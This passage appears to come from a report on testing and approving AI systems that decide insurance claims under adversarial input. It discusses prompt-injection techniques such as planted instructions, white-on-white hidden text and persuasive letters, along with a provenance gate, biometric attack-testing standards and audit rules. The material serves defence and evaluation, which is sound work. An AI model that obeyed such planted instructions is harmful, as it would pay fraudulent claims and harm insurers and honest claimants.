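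Most attempts to fix this problem focus on conformal prediction, a related method that returns a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of containing the right one. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that changes too small to notice can greatly reduce how often the set contains the right answer. Robust versions calculate how far any change within a fixed limit could have moved each answer's score, then return a larger set that includes every answer that might have been in the set for the unaltered case. The right answer therefore stays in the set as often as it would have without the attack.

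Many of these versions estimate the possible change by adding random noise to the input. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) does this with a single noisy copy. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could break the guarantee. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and Kuipers, 2024) instead uses software that proves limits on a neural network's output, so it covers more ways of measuring the size of a change to the input. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) attacks the calibration cases too. When the strength of that attack was suitable, the sets contained the right answer about as often as intended over a range of later attack strengths.

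All of this requires a limit on how much the attacker can change, measured as a distance between inputs. That is reasonable for the pixels of a photograph, but nobody has a good measure of the distance between a claim with a flawed argument and the same claim without it. The insurer can still follow Qian and Xing's idea by including hostile claims when it sets the threshold, but the result would apply only to attacks like the ones it included.

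### Rules that don't use confidence

The insurer can also decide which claims to refer without using the system's confidence. Guidance from the cloud company AWS classifies AI agents' actions by their consequences. An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone, must notify its operator of medium-risk ones, and needs a person's approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. Code outside the model enforces these tiers, so manipulating the model doesn't change them.

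For the insurer, the simplest such rule is to send every claim above £1,000 to a person, so that no argument in a letter can raise an automatic payment above that limit. A claimant could understate the amount to avoid review, but she would then receive less. The rule doesn't stop bad claims below £1,000 or large repairs split into several claims. If 30% of the 10,000 claims exceed the limit, handling them manually costs £75,000 a year, and some of them would have been easy to automate. Review reduces losses only if the same letter doesn't deceive the reviewer.

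The insurer could also base referral on who wrote the text that changed the decision. Wang and colleagues' Provenance Gate does this by repeating the decision without untrusted comments. It divides a case into the original record, later entries from authorised sources, and entries from anyone else. The steps are:

1. The system decides the case with all the entries, as it normally would.
2. The gate removes the unauthorised entries and has the system decide again.
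3. The gate returns the second decision. If the two differ, it reports that unauthorised text tried to change the outcome.

Suppose a system refuses a claim because the record shows that the policy has lapsed. A member of staff then corrects the record to show that the policy was in force, while a neighbour adds an argument for refusal. With both entries present, the system might still refuse, so the correction would seem to have made no difference. But when the gate reruns the decision with only the correction, the system pays. The gate therefore repeats the decision even when the outcome looks stable.

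An authorised entry might reinterpret the rule instead of correcting a fact. So if an authorised entry changes the decision, the gate queries the model on whether any entry changed the rule. It refers the case to a person unless the model gives "no" a probability of at least one half. It also refers cases where the decision without the comments is exactly on a boundary. The procedure takes at most one extra query.

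Comments can't influence the gate, because it calculates its output only from the system's answers to the record and the authorised entries. The attacker's text isn't in those inputs, so no wording can affect the output, even if the attacker knows exactly how the gate works. This proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, which is approximately true of Jev, and that the application labels every source correctly. It doesn't show that the decision is right, because the gate repeats any mistake the model makes without the comments.

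The gate stopped all 75 successful LEVER attacks on Jev, holding 74 and referring one to a person. Four defences that changed the prompt each stopped between 31 and 43 of these attacks. The gate also stopped all 225 attacks on five other models. These results mainly confirm that the software works as designed, since the proof already implies them.

It is less clear whether the gate lets genuine updates through. Wang and colleagues tested this on 18 records, each with one authorised change of fact. With Jev, the gate accepted all the changes it was tested on, but with so few records the true rate of wrongly held updates could still be about 15%. With the smallest model, kev-0.8B, the gate wrongly held or referred 45.5% of the updates.

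The gate's main limit for an insurer is that the untrusted text is often the case to be decided. Without the boiler owner's text, the system has nothing to decide. If the insurer instead treats her form as part of the trusted record, the gate does not protect against anything she writes there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no defence of this kind works against unlabelled text inside the record, such as the sentences JevOut inserts.

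The insurer can still use the idea for part of the file. The system could decide each claim with and without the covering letter, and send the claim to a person if it would pay only with the letter. This would stop the neighbour's opinion from causing an automatic payment, but would not catch a false cause of damage ticked on the form. It would also delay honest claimants whose letters contain a fact that the form has no room for. If 4% of the 10,000 claims were of that kind, the extra reviews would cost £10,000 a year.

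## Rules for approving automation

The insurer still has to decide which test results are good enough to let a system settle claims. Companies that check identity by face or fingerprint have long set separate limits for errors on genuine users and for successful attacks. The insurer can use much of their method, but not the same limits.

### Two limits in biometric identity checks

A phone that unlocks by face can turn away its owner, or it can let in someone holding up the owner's photograph. Biometric testers call the second case a presentation attack, because the attacker presents something false to the camera. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard numbered 30107-3, defines separate error rates for attacks and for genuine users:

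- The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the attack detector takes for genuine.
- The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks.
- The *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR) is the share of attacks of one type that the whole system accepts, after it has also compared the face with the stored one.

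APCER and IAPAR can differ because a blurred photograph might pass as a live face but then fail to match the owner. For the insurer, IAPAR is the closest measure to an attack success rate, and BPCER is the closest to a false alarm rate on honest look-alikes.

Testers rate each type of attack separately because an average can hide a weakness. In an example from ISO/IEC, one system detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another detects 85% of the attacks of each type. The first system has the better average but is less secure, unless something else keeps attackers from using the tenth type. System A has the same weakness in three of its 40 techniques.

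The 2023 edition also introduced a combined score that adds IAPAR to the false reject rate, the share of genuine users the system turns away. A system that turned everyone away would have a perfect IAPAR of zero but a combined score of 100%. But like a pooled average, the sum gives both errors equal weight.

### The FIDO Alliance's current limits

Certification schemes set the pass marks for the measures that the standard defines. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for passwordless sign-in, certifies fingerprint and face sensors, as well as services that compare a selfie with an identity document. The limits below come from its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). A false accept here means the system accepts a stranger who is not trying to deceive it.

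| Certificate | Test subjects | False accepts | False rejects | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% per type |
| Sensor, BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% per type |
| Sensor, BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per type |
| Sensor, BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% per type |
| Selfie check, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per type, 4% overall |
| Selfie check, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 5% or 7% | 7% per type, 4% overall |

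At Level 2 of the selfie check, the limit on false rejects is 5% if the reference picture comes electronically from the document and 7% if it comes from a photograph of the document. One paragraph of the requirements assigns the sensors' false-accept limits to different levels, but the requirements' table and statistics section agree on the figures above.

The false-accept limit at BioLevel 2+ is 700 times stricter than the limit on successful attacks. The false accept rate covers people who are not trying to impersonate the user, and the FIDO Alliance warns that it gives no information about a dedicated attack.

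For the attack test, 15 people enrol, and the laboratory builds a fake of each person for each of 14 attack types. It tries every fake ten times, which makes 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total. The 7% limit allows at most ten successes in 150 attempts.

The Alliance sorts attacks into three levels by the time, skill and equipment they take. Level A attacks take less than a day and no skill, such as printing a photograph from social media. Level B attacks take up to a week and some proficiency, such as making a paper mask. Level C attacks take experts, longer preparation and special materials, such as silicone. Laboratories test six types from Level A and eight from Level B, four of which they tailor to the product, but none from Level C. A certificate is therefore not evidence that a product can resist experts. The boiler owner would belong in Level A. A repair firm that refines its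 invoices over a year has more time than Level B allows.

Laboratories also leave out injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a video straight into the software. For selfie checks, the vendor only has to document its protections, and the laboratory checks that document. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that an international standard for detecting these attacks is still in development.

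Other schemes set different limits. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes the American laboratory's Level 2 test, which allowed 1% of 750 attacks to succeed, across five attack types. If that limit applies to the total, one type could account for all seven permitted successes and succeed in nearly 5% of its attempts. The difference between "below 1%" and "below 7%" is therefore smaller than it looks.

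### How much evidence a pass requires

The FIDO Alliance certifies a product only if the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval is below the limit for both its false accept rate and its false reject rate. In the Alliance's simulation with 245 subjects and 298,900 comparisons between different people, a product could make about 23 false accepts, a measured rate of about 1 in 13,000, and still pass the limit of 1 in 10,000.

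The laboratory calculates the interval by resampling whole people, so that ten attempts by one person don't count as ten independent cases. If there are no false rejects, it also counts people instead of attempts. With 25 people, the upper limit is 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just below the permitted 7%. The 1.61 replaces the 3 in the rule of three because the confidence level is 80% instead of 95%. However, two fingers of one person may count as two subjects, so "245 subjects" can mean 123 people.

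For attacks, the Alliance uses the raw count without a confidence interval. Ten successful attacks in 150 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 4% to 12%, before allowing for clustering. If one attack type has a true success rate of 9% against a product, the product has about a one-in-five chance of passing on that type.

The attack limit also applies to a single transaction. The Alliance caps selfie checks at five transactions per user but has laboratories turn the cap off during tests. If each transaction had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who used all five would get in about 30% of the time.

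An optional fairness test requires a false reject rate below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. This works like the insurer's maximum rate of wrongful refusals for each group of claimants.

### What supervisors and the law ask for

American bank supervisors have no comparable numbers. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced their best-known guidance on models, a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. Two other regulators issued the same guidance. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

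The new guidance describes good practice, in which a bank generally validates a model before its first use, has independent experts challenge it, compares its output with real outcomes and monitors it afterwards. The same principles apply to a model the bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. The bank sets its own thresholds for acceptable performance. The section on validation doesn't mention hostile cases.

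The guidance isn't binding, and the Federal Reserve says supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of models. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a scoring model on tabular data but not a language model that writes out its decision. Typed decision models are as hard to classify here as in NIST's taxonomy, because they output a probability, which fits the guidance's definition of a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A bank could use this ambiguity to avoid validating one, but the risk to its customers would be the same under either reading. The regulators plan to ask banks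 for information about their use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, described that request as still planned.

European law is more explicit about attacks. Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems will have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Providers will have to declare their systems' accuracy and how they measured it. Where appropriate, they will also have to address threats such as inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't set a numerical threshold for an appropriate level. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment, and pricing for life and health insurance, but not settling household repair claims.

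Of these sources, only the certification schemes give numerical limits, and those are for faces, fingerprints, eyes and voices, so the insurer has to choose its own.

### A rule written before the results

Suppose the insurer writes this rule before anyone runs the test:

- The lower end of the 95% interval for clean accuracy must be at least 91%.
- The upper end of the 95% interval for the attack success rate must be at most 6%.
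- The interval for attacks must assume a correlation of 0.3 between cases that use the same technique.

The limits are based on what the insurer can afford. At the costs assumed earlier, a system that just met both limits would cost about £20.70 per claim if 1% of claims were hostile, compared with £25 for manual handling. It would stay cheaper until about 2.6% of claims were hostile.

| | Limit | System A | System B |
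|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, lower end | at least 91% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Attack success, upper end, independent cases | at most 6% | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| Attack success, upper end, correlation of 0.3 | at most 6% | 17.3% | 8.8% |

A fails whether or not the insurer accounts for clustering, because its measured rate of 10% is already above the limit. B fails when the rule accounts for correlation between its hostile cases. If those cases were independent, B would pass narrowly, since 14 flips instead of 12 would have made it fail.

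B's failure means the test hasn't shown B to be safe enough. Its true rate could be as low as about 1%. To pass with the same measured rate, B would need about 1,040 correctly decided base cases instead of 372. At ten cases per technique, that takes about 110 techniques. With five cases per technique, the insurer would need about 133 techniques but only about 670 cases in total.

Someone who wants to buy B could object, with some justification, to the assumed correlation. If each of B's 12 flips came from a different technique, as in the earlier example, B's results show no clustering. A correlation estimated from them would be close to zero, which would bring the upper end back to about 5.6%. An estimate is fairer to a system like B, but a fixed value is easier to check and leaves less room for argument. The insurer could reasonably have chosen either before the test. If it switches to the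 estimate because B failed, the limit no longer protects it from its own wish to automate.

The confidence level matters just as much. With the FIDO Alliance's one-sided 80% interval, B's upper end would be about 5.1% even with the 0.3 correlation, and B would pass. But a system whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes about one time in five with that interval, compared with about one time in 40 with the insurer's.

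The rule also has to cover second attempts. That one-in-40 chance rises to about 12% if a vendor can take five separate tests and keep the best result. The insurer could allow one extension of the test and count the old and new cases together. Only a system whose measured rate is within the limit would qualify, which includes B but not A.

A limit for each technique, like the Alliance's limit for each attack type, would be useful but needs many more cases. With only ten cases, even a technique that flips none of them could have a true success rate of up to 26%. The insurer can still use a rough screen, such as rejecting any system that flips on more than three of the ten cases for one technique. That would catch A's three weak points. For techniques that flip two or three cases, testers can write 50 new cases and judge the technique on those alone.

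Whoever writes the rule should also record the model version, the instructions, the confidence threshold and the number of attempts per case, and state whether a needless referral counts as an error. Neither the developers nor the manager whose budget depends on the savings should write the rule.

### Testing the people who decide now

The insurer can't know whether a 6% limit is stricter or looser than current practice until it tests its staff on the same hostile cases.

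The insurer can't test its handlers in quite the same way, because a handler who sees the boiler claim twice, once with the neighbour's remark, will remember it. So the insurer splits its handlers into two groups. One group decides the attacked version of half the claims and the base version of the rest, and the other group does the reverse. At ten minutes a claim, the 800 decisions take about 133 hours. The insurer should mix the test claims into ordinary work, because people look harder when they know they are being tested. Staff should know in general that test claims circulate, and someone has to stop payments on them.

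This design compares different people, so it can't identify flips. It only shows how far accuracy falls. Suppose staff decide 376 of the 400 base versions correctly (94%) and 336 of the attacked versions (84%). Both systems then do better than staff under attack, since A gets 85.5% and B gets 90%. The results by type of attack might look like this:

| What the attack adds or changes | Cases | Correct, staff | Correct, B |
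|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 70 | 66 | 64 |
| Argument or opinion | 90 | 82 | 79 |
| Planted instruction | 110 | 105 | 99 |
| False facts | 130 | 83 | 118 |
| All | 400 | 336 | 360 |

In this example, B beats staff only on false facts, perhaps because it compares every date in the file while a busy handler skips some. Staff do better on everything else, including instructions hidden as white text on a white page, which can't influence them because they can't see it. If real attackers mostly plant instructions, replacing staff with B would increase successful fraud even though B has the better overall score.

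Equal scores wouldn't mean equal risk either. Twenty handlers have different blind spots, and a claimant can't choose who opens the file, whereas a trick that works on B today will probably work on the next hundred claims. This is a good reason to hold software to a stricter limit than the staff it replaces, but the limit can still be too strict. If staff lose about a tenth of their correct decisions under attack, as they do here, rejecting every system that can't prove a loss rate below 1% leaves the insurer with the weaker defence.

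The insurer could also use the comparison to divide the work. B would check every file for contradictory dates and amounts, and people would decide the claims in which the covering letter changes B's answer.

### From the test to full use

If B passes after the extended test, the insurer should first run it alongside staff without letting its decisions affect claimants. At 10,000 claims a year, a three-month trial would cover about 2,500 new claims. If B and the handlers disagree on 10% of them, reviewers who see neither decision can settle those 250 in about 42 hours. They should also review a random sample of 100 claims on which B and the handlers agreed.

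This stage tests B on current claims and shows whether real files reach it in the same form as the test files. It can't show how attackers will respond, because nobody gains by fooling a system whose decisions have no effect.

A limited release adds that incentive while capping the losses. Suppose half the claims are for less than £500, and the insurer sends a random fifth of those to B. B then decides about 1,000 claims a year. Staff decide similar claims over the same period, so the comparison is fair. Random assignment also stops a repair firm from steering its invoices to B.

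But for a firm with 200 invoices a year, B would decide only about 20, too few for the firm to learn much by trial and error. A quiet trial is therefore weak evidence of how B would perform after full release. The insurer should expand in steps, first to more of the small claims and then to larger amounts, and audit each step before taking the next.

After full release, a random audit is the most dependable check because it doesn't rely on the system's confidence. If 20 of a month's 830 claims use a new trick, a random sample of 100 has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only five use it, the chance is 47%. The auditor still has to recognise the trick, so it also helps to look for patterns across claims, such as the same passage in letters from unrelated claimants, or a firm whose share of paid invoices suddenly rises.

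The insurer should decide in advance what will make it stop automating decisions. For example, it might return all claims with repairers' invoices to staff once auditors find two successful attacks of the same kind in a month. Someone outside the team that runs the system needs the authority to do this without a meeting.

### Keeping the test sets and the approval up to date

Each attack that gets through should be added to the hostile set. Testers save the file exactly as the system received it, remove personal details, and determine the correct outcome by blind review. If the technique is new, they write about ten cases that use it in different words, give some to the developers, and hold back the rest.

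Held-back cases can also leak through the test itself, because an insurer that tests a hosted model sends every case to the vendor. The FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024) addresses the same risk. After a major software change that affects matching, a laboratory may retest a sensor on data from the earlier test only if the vendor never received it. The insurer can ask for a contract that forbids the vendor to store test cases or train on them. If it can't get one, it should treat each case as used after its first test and keep new cases in reserve.

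Any change to the system also raises the question of whether the old results still hold. ISO/IEC caution that even slight changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements of attack detection useless. Under the Alliance's policy, a minor software change needs a written analysis of its impact, a major one needs a retest, and any software change that comes with a new sensor needs a new certification. The insurer could adopt a similar schedule:

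| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Recalculate all scores from the stored probabilities |
| Instructions or wording of the question | Both sets, plus a new adaptive search |
| Model or model version | Both sets, a new search and a new choice of threshold |
| New document type or field | New hostile cases for that field, then both sets |
| New filter before the model | Both sets, with separate results for honest look-alikes |

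A new threshold is the easiest change to check because it changes only the rule for acting on the model's answers. But it can turn many referrals into payments, so the insurer should apply the approval rule again.

For the other changes, the insurer should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare their decisions case by case. Cisco's proposed tolerance of three percentage points would equal 12 of the 400 hostile claims. If a new version is more accurate on clean cases but its accuracy on hostile cases falls by more than that tolerance, it should go back to the developers, even if it still meets the minimum levels.

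Some changes happen without notice, for example when a vendor updates a hosted model under the same name. The insurer can detect many of these by sending the same 400 base cases every week. If the system's noise floor is as low as Jev's 0.17%, fewer than one correct answer should turn wrong in a typical week. If eight turn wrong in one week, something has changed, and the insurer should return to manual handling until it has repeated the full test. These 400 cases should not come from the held-back set.

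Attackers may change their techniques even when the system stays the same. FIDO certificates for selfie checks expire after three years, but an insurer whose repair firms can try a new phrase every month should probably renew its approval every year, after testing the system against techniques that weren't in the previous test.
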